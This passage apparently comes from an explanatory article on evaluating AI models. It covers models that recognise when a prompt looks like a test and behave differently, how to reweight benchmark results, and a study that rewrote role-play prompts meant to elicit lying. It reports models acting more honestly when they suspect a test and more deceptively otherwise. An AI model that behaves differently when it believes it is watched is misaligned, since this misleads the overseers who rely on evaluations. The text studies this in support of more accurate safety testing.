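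This matters most for handcrafted safety tests. OpenAI points out that people who write these tests usually have particular kinds of misbehaviour in mind, so the tests are less informative about everything else a model might do in deployment.

### Prompts that look like tests

A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the prompts it identifies as tests and on 5% of the others. If it identifies every prompt in the benchmark as a test, the misbehavior rate will still be 1% after reweighting the benchmark to match any mix of tasks, languages and users.

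If the model mistakes a fifth of the test prompts in each task for real ones, the tester can treat recognition of tests as another variable W and give those prompts a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5. This requires knowing which prompts the model recognised as tests, and a common measure is how often its responses mention being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that a language model called Beam mentions being tested at similar rates in safety tests and in deployment traffic, except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so grouping prompts by this measure is unreliable.

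A test result can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a strange request makes a model suspect a test, and real users send equally strange requests equally often, the model will be just as suspicious in deployment and the result still applies. Suspicion caused by an unconvincing fake file system would not arise in real use.

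#### Rewriting the prompts

When every prompt looks like a test, the tester has to edit the prompts or find new ones. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) edited 371 role-playing prompts that gave a model a reason to lie. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to score how realistic each prompt looked. To make the prompts more natural, another model wrote seven new versions of each, and the researchers kept the version with the highest score, or the original if none scored higher. They then ran six models, most from 2025, on the original and edited prompts.

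On average, deceptive responses fell by 25.5 percentage points, while honest ones rose by 12.6 and refusals by 12.8. The smallest model's responses barely changed. If the responses changed because the models recognized the original prompts as tests, those prompts made the models look more deceptive than they would be in use, and no weighting of the original responses could have revealed that.

But the edits may have changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee whose manager asks why he missed a deadline, and it makes up a technical problem, which counts as deceptive. In the edited version, a user who has missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and the model recommends honesty. Playing a character who lies is different from advising a real person to lie, so a model could respond differently for reasons unrelated to whether the prompt looks like a test. The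 other examples that Xiong and colleagues print also switch from role-play to advice. They checked by hand that all 371 edits kept the original intent, but that check can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of this switch. A comparison that made the prompts more realistic while keeping the role-play could separate them.

The edits also left most prompts looking like tests, since the share that looked like real use by the probe's threshold rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%. Editing doesn't show how often people send such requests, so a tester who wants a failure rate for a particular deployment still has to weight the edited prompts by that deployment's mix of requests.
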